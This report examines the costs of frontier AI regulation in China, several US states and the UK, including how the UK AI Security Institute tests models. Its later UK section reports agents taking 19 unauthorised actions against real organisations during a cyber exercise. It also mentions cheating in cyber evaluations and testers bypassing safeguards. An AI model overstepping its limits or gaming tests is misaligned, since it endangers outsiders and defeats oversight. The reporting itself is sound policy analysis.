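*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) found subtler changes. Models rated how acceptable people's conduct was in various scenarios. DeepSeek's ratings differed most from those of four Western models when the scenario was in Mandarin and concerned institutions. Content moderation would explain the pattern, but DeepSeek was the only Chinese model in the study and the analysis was exploratory.

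The rules probably do not account for all of the slant. Researchers writing in Nature found Chinese state-coordinated media in the data that developers use to train language models (reported in Fortune, 2026). Several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from that material at rates of 3% to nearly 10%. A Chinese developer that faced no political rules would still have trained on some of that material.

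All these studies test for censorship, not for lost general capability. To measure any capability lost to China's rules, a researcher would need to compare the same model before and after its political training, and usually only the developer has both versions.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the damage is limited to political and closely related topics. In the 145-question study, the gap between Chinese and foreign models was smaller on less sensitive prompts. In *InfoOps Bench*, DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the benign requests, compared with 70% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But both results measure willingness to answer and don't show whether the answers are correct.

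### What the strength of Chinese models proves

Some observers argue that China's rules must have done little to hold back its developers, because Chinese models are so good. Early versions of this argument focused on the government's intentions. In *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand*, Zhang (2023) wrote that the state was trying to bolster the industry, and in 2024 Zhang argued that lenient rules might give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over European and American ones. DeepSeek's success in 2025 seemed to confirm that strict political control and advanced AI could coexist.

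As of December 2026, the best models with downloadable weights are Chinese. They are some months behind the strongest American models on sale, and American laboratories have better, unreleased models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese models because the models are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The report's examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The chairs considered the trend a security risk, so they had no interest in promoting the models.

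This evidence rules out the possibility that filing and political training badly damaged the models' general abilities, because American companies with other models to choose from would not then be building products on them. It is much weaker evidence that the harm is close to zero, because nobody can observe how good the same models would have been without the rules. A company that uses a model to write code would also never notice most of the political refusals.

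The gap between Chinese models and the leading ones doesn't show how much the rules have slowed Chinese developers, because several other influences are probably larger and work in opposite directions. Suppose that Chinese models are six months behind. If a shortage of chips set them back eight months and state support recovered four, the rules could account for the other two. If the chip shortage set them back six months and state support made no difference, the rules caused no delay.

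The shortage of computing power is the best documented of these influences. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the effect was modest at first because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the limits. By 2025, the shortage may have been delaying DeepSeek's next model. Blaming the entire gap on regulation would therefore overstate the effect of China's rules.

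State support may have covered costs of China's rules that would otherwise have shown up in weaker products. Local governments and state-owned companies rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models in early 2025, while venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half from a year earlier. To keep talent in place, the government also reportedly told headhunters to stop approaching DeepSeek's staff, and some employees surrendered their passports. These measures may have helped DeepSeek in the short run, but they could put off engineers who want to work abroad.

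The American companies may also be using a less restricted product than the one Chinese users get. ChinaTalk reported that Chinese chatbots are controlled through both training and a keyword filter that can force the user to restart the conversation. A company that downloads the weights gets the restrictions from training but not the filter, and can fine-tune the model further. Liu and colleagues found that even open-weight models refused more often when a request concerned China, so some of the restrictions remain in the downloaded model. The popularity of these models abroad is therefore weak evidence about how much the filters limit what users in China can do with them.

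### Easier filing and new duties

In August 2024, Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the CAC, made the clearest official statement about cost when he promised to improve the filing process for large models and "reduce compliance costs for enterprises", in Bit Wise's translation. One lawyer told Bit Wise that another reason for reform was that the CAC could not keep up with the number of filings. The CAC was considering requiring the full procedure only for high-risk models. It had relaxed its reviews of data exports in much the same way earlier that year, partly because of a similar backlog.

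Registrations have grown rapidly since then. This fits Zhuang's promise, but it would also have happened if more companies had chosen to build on filed models. The CAC has not published an estimate of what companies save.

China has also put off a general AI law. The Carnegie Endowment dates the delay to the years after ChatGPT's release, when the government wanted Chinese companies to catch up and preferred to adjust existing rules piece by piece. The International Bar Association's *China's regulation of artificial intelligence* confirms that China has not enacted a law aimed directly at AI. The delay spared developers new duties, but the motive appears to have been economic growth and competition with the United States rather than a calculation of compliance costs.

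The Carnegie Endowment expected the pressure for control to return once China's leaders felt technologically strong again, though a weak economy might restrain it. Developments since DeepSeek's breakthrough fit that mixed forecast. In March 2025, regulators adopted rules requiring providers to label AI-generated content with visible notices and tags embedded in the file, starting that September. Labeling adds compliance costs but does not reduce the model's abilities.

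Developers of companion chatbots face stricter duties. In December 2025, the CAC published draft rules for AI services that imitate human interaction, according to *人工智能月刊* (2025), a monthly review by the law firm Merits & Tree. Yin and colleagues report that companion services with a million registered users must now undergo a security assessment and that app stores must check a service's compliance before listing it. The threshold exempts small companies, but they can still face severe penalties. Prosecutors have brought criminal charges against the founder of one companion app, Alien Chat, over pornographic content that its AI generated.

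The burden has therefore shifted more than it has fallen. A company can add a filed model to a shopping app more easily than it could have in 2023, but one that offers a popular AI companion has new duties. In its November 2026 notice, the CAC said filing was meant to promote innovation and orderly use. The notice also requires apps already on the market to display the name and filing number of the model they use.

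## US federal reporting rules and state laws, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, the White House secured voluntary safety commitments from seven leading AI companies. Eight more, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined in September. According to the White House, the companies promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to protect unreleased models against theft. The commitments set no passing standard, waiting period or penalty, so each company could decide how much to spend on them. In later disputes about cost, supporters of binding rules could argue that a law would only require what the companies had already promised.

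### Reports on large training runs

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies for national defence. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required developers of the most powerful models to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their measures to protect models from theft, and the results of any tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons.

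Until the department set its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. By the rule of thumb used above for the EU threshold, a model with a trillion parameters would pass 10²⁶ operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10²³. Companies also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, which in theory could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in less than twelve days.

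Under the order, a developer had to report its test results but did not have to pass the tests or wait for a reply before releasing the model. The order therefore directly added compliance costs but did not reduce the model's capability or delay its release.

The Commerce Department estimated that cost in September 2024, when its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, companies would report the large training runs they planned for the next six months, then answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. The bureau expected compliance to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. It thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies.

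The 5,000 hours come to 333 for each of the 15 companies. CCIA (2024), the trade association that had also criticised the EU's AI Act, replied that this figure "vastly underestimates" the work but offered no figure of its own. It asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), from the think tank ITIF, objected to the threshold itself, arguing that computing power is a poor measure of risk and that reporting would burden open-source projects, which often have no clear owner. ITIF preferred a threshold based on performance. That would identify dangerous models more accurately, but developers could no longer tell before training whether the rule applied to them.

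Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, tried to check the bureau's figure in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025). He asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours needed in the first year. ChatGPT estimated 280, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Rinehart concluded that official estimates were probably too low, although one of the three answers was below the bureau's figure and another was close to it. The chatbots also had no data on companies' actual hours, since the rule had never taken effect.

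Even the highest of these estimates is small for a company that trains frontier models. At $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers that Rinehart took from a California study, 1,140 hours would cost about $115,000, or about 0.1% of a $100 million training run. Rinehart also cited a much higher estimate, $570,000 to $815,500 per company per year, from Peko Wan, the head of a cryptocurrency payments company. At the same wage, that would pay for at least 5,600 hours per company, more than the bureau expected from the whole industry.

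Official estimates of paperwork are often unreliable, and they can be too low or too high. Rinehart reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 such estimates in 2018. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

The dispute ended without a final rule. President Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 with the order "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Three days later he signed a second order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which described existing AI policies as barriers to innovation and called for AI systems free of ideological bias. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early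 Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises the approach as reducing regulatory burdens and promoting innovation. Neither order quantified the reporting burden, and the bureau's estimate suggests that it was light.

### What SB 1047 would have required

California's legislature went further than Biden had. In August 2024 it passed State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have made it illegal to release some models. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, and versions of those models that another company had modified at a computing cost of more than $10 million (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024).

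Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol. The protocol would have had to explain how the developer would test for "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The developer could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable such harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

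The bill contained no fixed waiting period, so any delay would have depended on the length and results of a developer's own tests. An earlier version, described in June by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), could have caused longer delays. From 2028, it would have required developers to obtain a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model. The final bill replaced the certificate with the yearly audit. It also required "reasonable care" to avoid critical harm, whereas the June version had required "reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk of it.

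Objections to the burden on developers changed SB 1047 well before it reached Governor Gavin Newsom. Anthropic had asked for many of the changes made that summer, arguing that the earlier approach was too rigid for a field in which the best safety methods were still being researched. In a letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) wrote that legislators had eliminated a proposed state agency for frontier models and greatly narrowed the state's power to punish a developer before any harm occurred.

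### Would developers leave California?

Opponents predicted that the bill would slow developers or drive them away. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The company preferred federal rules because it considered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks a national security matter. Meta argued that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, according to ThePrint. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist, warned that its penalties and its restrictions on open-source models would harm innovation across the country.

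*Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), by the consultancy Encina Advisors, made the most detailed economic case against the bill. It concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI industries would close or leave the state. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition opposing the bill, publicised the study in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024).

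The study did not estimate how many companies would leave, how much compliance would cost or how long releases would take. Encina acknowledged that the loss was difficult to quantify and gave figures for the size of the industry. For example, it counted 111,259 jobs and about $1.86 billion in state income tax in the official category that contains OpenAI and Anthropic. But that category covers research in the physical, engineering and life sciences, except nanotechnology and biotechnology. Few of its 3,496 workplaces could have spent $100 million on training a model.

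Encina's better argument was that legal uncertainty could deter companies the bill did not clearly cover. It quoted the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had asked whether the $100 million threshold included researchers' salaries and the cost of acquiring data. The bill largely settled that question by counting only the cost of computing, at average market prices. Start-ups could still have worried that the law would cover them as they grew, although the threshold would have kept most of them out.

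Wiener replied that moving away would not help a company, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in California. He added that technology companies had made the same prediction about the state's data privacy law and that it had not come true (Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024)). These arguments did not address an earlier warning from Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from San Jose, that companies might not release models in California. Withholding models would have been costly, however, because companies would have lost customers in the most populous state.

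The Assembly committee called the requirements "not onerous" because they resembled tests that developers already claimed to perform. Anthropic was in a better position to judge because it had experience with its own safety policy. In a letter earlier that summer, it wrote that it had applied the policy to two major product launches and found it a reasonable burden for any company able to train a $100 million model. In August, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Anthropic gave no figures for staff time or delays, and it stood to gain from a law that made its rivals adopt similar policies, but it would also have had to comply with the bill itself.

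### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Earlier that month he had said it would "have a chilling effect on the industry", according to TheWrap's *Newsom Vetoes Artificial Intelligence ‘Safety’ Bill*. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave mostly different reasons. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of the risks of their use. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the public could gain a false sense of security. He also objected that a large model would face strict standards even when it performed only basic functions.

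The $100 million threshold that Newsom criticised had been the main protection for small companies and had kept the bill's total cost down. His argument suggested regulating smaller models, which would have put more companies under the law. He mentioned the danger of curtailing innovation but did not estimate the cost. He also asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science", a standard that the economic case against the bill did not meet either.

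The public debate over how much SB 1047 would slow developers produced only predictions. Neither the bill's supporters nor its opponents seem to have published an estimate of how much capability a model would lose or how many days a release would slip. The claim that the bill would slow developers was worth investigating because delay could easily have been the largest cost. Even if its customers are patient, the invented company in the first section loses $20 million from a 30-day delay, or about $670,000 a day. A week of extra testing would cost it $4.7 million, about forty times the $115,000 that Claude's estimate implied for a year of federal reporting.

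### Cheaper laws in California, New York and Illinois

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics and industry experts to recommend a new approach. In September 2025, he signed SB 53, another bill sponsored by Wiener. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) describes it as partly a product of the group's recommendations. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Any developer of a frontier model must publish a report about the model by the time of its release.

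SB 53 became cheaper to comply with as it moved through the legislature. A July 2025 version still required yearly audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law does not. In September, the same committee said legislators had changed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Anthropic endorsed the bill that month.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The legislature's 2025 version banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The planned amendment would remove the ban (DLA Piper, 2025) and replace thresholds based on the cost of computing with a $500 million revenue test (Loring, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). Hochul signed the amended law in March 2026, and it takes effect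 on 1 January 2027.

The table compares SB 1047 with the two laws. Its deadline and fines for SB 1047 come from the June 2024 version.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Test the model; no release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Publish a report on the model | Publish a report on the model |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
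| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | 72 hours |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Money threshold | $100 million in computing for training | $500 million in yearly revenue for the main duties | $500 million in yearly revenue for the main duties |
| Highest fine | 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour; 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation | $1 million; $3 million for a repeat |

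Dropping the ban on releasing dangerous models did the most to reduce the possible burden on developers. Under SB 1047, a developer that found a serious danger might have had to withhold or retrain a finished model, losing time and capability. The later laws let it release the model if it publishes the required information and follows its own framework. They therefore add little delay for a developer that already tests its models, but they also give the state less power to stop a dangerous release.

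The revenue test protects young companies. A start-up that spends $200 million on a training run but has few customers would have faced SB 1047's full requirements, but has only the lighter duties under the later laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 1047 also put obligations on computing providers and auditors, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers.

The fines fell sharply too. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the original RAISE Act set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047's percentages would have produced the same sums for a model that cost $100 million to develop. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the main duties, and less than the invented company would lose from two days' delay. A developer that was late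 with its paperwork could therefore find it cheaper to release the model and risk the fine.

Illinois then adopted a requirement that California had dropped. Its SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law's audit requirement starts in 2028, and its other duties take effect at the start of 2027. Developers will have to pay auditors and spend staff time on the audits, but a yearly audit need not delay any particular release.

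Rinehart made the only detailed estimate of what one of these state laws would cost a developer, in AEI's *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*. Rinehart asked leading chatbots to read the unamended RAISE Act and estimate the hours of work it would require. Their estimates for the first year ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours, which Rinehart described as effectively a full-time job. At the lawyers' wage used above, the top of that range would cost about $283,000, equivalent to about ten hours' delay for the invented company. The method has the same weakness as before, and the amended law requires less, but the estimate shows the critics' own view of the cost.

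### One federal rule or fifty state ones

In May 2025, before most state AI laws existed, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. In July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

In December 2025, Trump tried to limit state laws by executive order. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to identify those that conflicted with federal policy. Trump argued in the order that state regulation "creates a patchwork of 50 different regimes" and is especially hard on start-ups, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. In March 2026, the administration sent Congress a framework for a single national approach. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, and Lathrop GPM advised clients that June that the laws would remain enforceable until a court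 or Congress intervened.

Supporters of a single rule argue that a national company in practice has to follow the strictest state's law. If Illinois requires an audit, a developer that sells its model nationwide has to pay for one even though California doesn't require it. States can also define terms differently, so lawyers have to check whether one document satisfies every law. A law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), described the amended act as "another unique state standard" despite its similarities to California's.

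Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) said that state legislators had introduced more than 1,100 AI-related bills that year. They estimated that applying Colorado's AI law nationwide could lead to the loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output by 2030. They also reported that 65% of small businesses were concerned about the costs of conflicting state and local laws, and that a third would reduce their use of AI if they faced rules like those in Colorado and California.

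These figures have little bearing on frontier developers. Colorado's law mainly addresses discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions about people, and it applies to many ordinary businesses. The Chamber based its job-loss estimate on another group's projection that the law would lower productivity by 1%, which it extended to the whole country. That group had also projected that Colorado alone would lose 40,000 jobs. Colorado has less than 2% of the country's population, so the same rate of loss nationwide would mean more than two million jobs, about three times the Chamber's figure. The result therefore depends heavily on the model used. Introduced bills also cost businesses nothing unless they pass.

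Opponents of a federal override can point out that the frontier laws largely exempt the start-ups the December order sought to protect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only build on someone else's model are not frontier developers under New York's law. The laws also overlap heavily. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) calls the scopes of SB 53 and the RAISE Act identical, apart from a few extra qualifications in New York. A developer can usually meet both incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, or within 24 when a threat is imminent. Cooley notes that both laws give developers a way to satisfy the state's incident rules through federal reports.

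A stronger objection is that overriding state laws without a federal replacement would remove the requirements altogether. Anthropic (2025) preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state laws but wrote that advances in AI "won’t wait for consensus in Washington". Wiener made the same argument in 2024, noting that Californians would have no data privacy law if the state had waited for Congress. Trump's June 2026 order on pre-release review did not provide a federal replacement, since its central testing arrangement is voluntary.

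The evidence supports a narrow case for national rules. Fifty different audits or reporting forms would waste money, and one good federal law would probably be cheaper to follow. But so far there are only three state frontier AI laws. They are fairly similar, and two had not taken effect by early December 2026. No one has shown that any of them has delayed a model.

The sponsors did not expect these laws to slow development much. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Wiener and the sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws called on the leading companies to make a separate, independently verified agreement to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up (Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*).

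## Voluntary testing in the UK, 2023 to 2026

The United Kingdom has no counterpart to California's SB 53 or the EU's AI Act. In a white paper of March 2023, *A Pro-innovation Approach to AI Regulation*, the then Conservative government decided against an AI statute. It asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines and communications, to apply five broad principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, in their own fields. Professional Security's *MPs on AI* notes that ministers preferred this to creating a regulator for AI.

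The government argued that rigid legal duties could hold back innovation and slow its own response to new technology, and that legislating too early would place undue burdens on business. It also worried that small firms would struggle with unclear or overlapping rules from several regulators. These arguments were mostly about compliance costs and uncertainty. Lost capability played little part, because the principles did not say how a model had to behave.

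In November 2023 the UK government hosted the first international summit on AI safety and founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to test the most advanced models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the institute's government funding at £360 million. Taxpayers therefore pay for most of the testing, and no developer appears to have published the cost of its share.

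### How AISI tests a model

AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it negotiates with each company. It has announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft and describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. In 2024 it agreed to test models jointly with its American counterpart.

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI published in October 2024, describes the institute's testing procedure. AISI writes and reviews its tests and drafts the format of its report before a model arrives, so that testing can start at once. It then asks the developer for both the version that users will get and a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. AISI also wants to be able to switch off the filters and fine-tune the model. A tester who sees only refusals can't tell whether a model lacks a dangerous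 ability or is refusing to use it.

In 2024 the institute examined four subjects:

- help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks;
- effects on people and society, such as manipulation;
- the ability to act for long periods without human control;
- the strength of the developer's safeguards.

AISI planned three levels of testing, in which a worrying result at one level leads to the next.

| Level | What it involves | Time needed |
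|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests on many subjects | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Work by hand to draw out the model's abilities, new attacks on its safeguards, some probing by experts | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full probing by experts, sometimes with trials that compare people working with and without the model | Several weeks |

These are AISI's own targets, which it called a work in progress, not records of how much time any developer gave it. If a model went through all three levels in turn and "several weeks" meant four, testing would take about six weeks.

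AISI reports its findings to the developer before launch, and the developer decides what to do about them. AISI cannot block a release. It also does not certify models, because it considers the science not developed enough to say confidently that a system is safe.

Developers evidently do not wait for public reports of test results before releasing their models, so the public usually learns the results after the launch. AISI and its American counterpart published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet four weeks after its release in October 2024, and one of OpenAI's o1 about two weeks after its release that December. AISI's findings on an early copy of Claude Opus 4.5 appeared two days after the model's release in November 2025. In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos Preview for safety testing, and The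 Star reports that AISI's findings came out six days after the announcement.

### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It told the institute to concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government presented this work as a way to boost economic growth, and on the same day ministers signed an agreement with Anthropic on the use of AI in public services. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris.

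Ministers seemed to be signalling that they saw security as a condition of growth and that British testers would not police chatbots' opinions, which the new Trump administration would have resented. The institute's work changed less than its new name suggested. It had already made weapons and cyberattacks priorities in 2024, and its team on social effects had begun to study criminal misuse. After the change, AISI still published research on whether chatbots misinform voters and how they persuade people. The new remit gave it no power over developers and did not affect how long they waited for its results.

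The growth argument also has a commercial side. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes an industry of British firms that check AI systems for customers. It employs 12,500 people and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy, and the government thinks it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Developers' spending on safety compliance is revenue for these firms. Britain has few frontier developers and many testers, so it has an unusual interest in this spending, though the revenue alone does not make the spending worthwhile.

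### Delays and repairs

No developer appears to have said publicly that British testing delayed a release. A long delay is unlikely under a voluntary arrangement, because a company in a hurry can launch without waiting. But a company could build two weeks of testing into its schedule and never mention it.

The cost of those two weeks depends on what else the developer is doing. Testing adds no delay if it runs alongside the developer's own final checks. If the hypothetical company in the first section had a finished model and was waiting only for AISI, two weeks would cost it $9.3 million, even if its customers were willing to wait, and six weeks would cost $28 million. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier model similar to the one the developer plans to release. This would move most of the work out of the final weeks, but AISI would then have to show that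 the results apply to the released model.

There is better evidence that testing leads to repairs. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the annual report of the institute's parent department, write that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests, though this does not show that they were fixed. In September 2025, Anthropic wrote that British and American government testers had found a way round its safeguards that worked on almost any forbidden subject, and that it had restructured those safeguards as a result. OpenAI reported the same month that AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that some of these reports led to engineering fixes. Neither company published how these repairs affected over-refusal or the computing needed for each answer.

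### Short tests and fast releases

Testers complain that they get too little time. AISI wrote in 2024 that doing rigorous work on tight timelines was a key challenge, particularly before a release. It warned that its quickest tests have low accuracy, and it advised against drawing strong conclusions from automated testing alone. A model that passes a quick test may therefore have abilities that a longer test would have revealed.

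In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that leading AI developers were pressing AISI to say which tests it would run, how long they would take and what would happen if it found a risk. These are reasonable questions for a company planning a launch, and AISI's three levels partly answer the one about how long tests take.

As models have become more capable, testing them well has taken more work and computing power. In 2026 AISI found that the measured ability of AI agents changed when it let them use more computing power, so a test with a tight limit can make a model look weaker than it is. It also found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability, so testers have to examine how a model reached an answer as well as the score. Tests also become too easy as models improve. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December that two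 OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the most difficult simulated network AISI had built.

Some of this work can be done faster without being less thorough. AISI has released a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough. Preparing tests in advance also saves time. Expert probing is harder to speed up, because specialists have to spend hours with the model itself, and developers keep changing it until shortly before launch.

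### The 19 unauthorised actions

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the institute's test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published a week later, disclosed that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity exercise. AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models, and the actions occurred in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

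That makes nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares are a poor guide to how often the models would behave this way elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert. The most serious attempts failed and AISI found no resulting harm, although in several cases only the caution of people outside the institute had prevented harm. To measure the most the models could do, AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The agents had not broken out of their test environment. Customers cannot buy the models without those filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not finish the task without going beyond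 its limits. AISI could not yet say how far the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

In this incident, the test itself put outsiders at risk, a problem missing from earlier debates about testing. AISI acknowledged that it had allowed weaker models open internet access and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It promised tighter limits on internet access, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and a review of how it designs tests.

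AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about nine weeks while several of its teams made these changes, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work.

The incident report gives no estimate of how much time or cost the safeguards will add to later tests. Much of the expense is probably one-time engineering. Monitoring will add to the cost of every test because it needs computing power and staff to investigate alarms, and any run the monitor stops by mistake has to start again. Staff will also have to justify internet access each time and check that every task has a proper solution. They can do most of this before a model arrives, so it need not lengthen the developer's wait.

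The tighter limits may also make the tests less realistic. A criminal would have open internet access, so an agent tested without it could appear less dangerous than it is. AISI says it wants to preserve realism, which will probably mean building imitations of the online services an attacker would use. That takes longer and costs more than connecting a test to the internet.

Developers kept releasing models during the pause. On 22 September, while AISI was still working on its safeguards, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A licensing system might have held up every frontier model during the nine weeks without a working tester. Because testing is voluntary, developers can carry on, but the public is worse off when tests happen late or not at all.

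### Seventeen days without access

AISI then lost access for a reason unrelated to the incident. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them (cited in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An official said the US wanted to secure its own systems first. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request also covered the three models launched on 22 September.

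The Trump administration reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption lasted only seventeen days, but it fell in a busy period for releases. It also showed that a developer's willingness to cooperate did not guarantee access, since a foreign government could ask the developer to stop.

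### The bill that has not appeared

British politicians had been discussing a law on frontier AI for more than two years by then. In *Governance of AI*, published before the July 2024 general election, the House of Commons science committee urged the next government to be ready to legislate if voluntary commitments proved insufficient. Labour won the election after promising binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. In its reply to the committee, the new government agreed that a law was needed, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It said it would shortly consult on its proposals and would give AISI a statutory basis.

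In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in step with the Trump administration and because they feared a law would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. That June the paper reported a further delay of at least a year, mainly because ministers now wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright.

eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that in July 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. He pointed out that AISI was already receiving recent frontier models before release. The White House's request undercut that argument eleven weeks later. In his October speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but stressed that one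 country could not deal with openly distributed models alone.

A week after the speech, the government proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes it as a very broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower purpose of learning how cyber incidents involving AI happen and preventing repeats. Ministers still have to consult industry and write the detailed rules, so the burden on developers is not yet known.

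On 18 November the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for much more in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identified ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of any legal right to examine a model or power to halt its release. The committee argued that safety rules would help the economy because businesses and the public will not adopt AI they do not trust. It cited estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth, but those estimates measure the value of using AI, not how much of that value depends on regulation.

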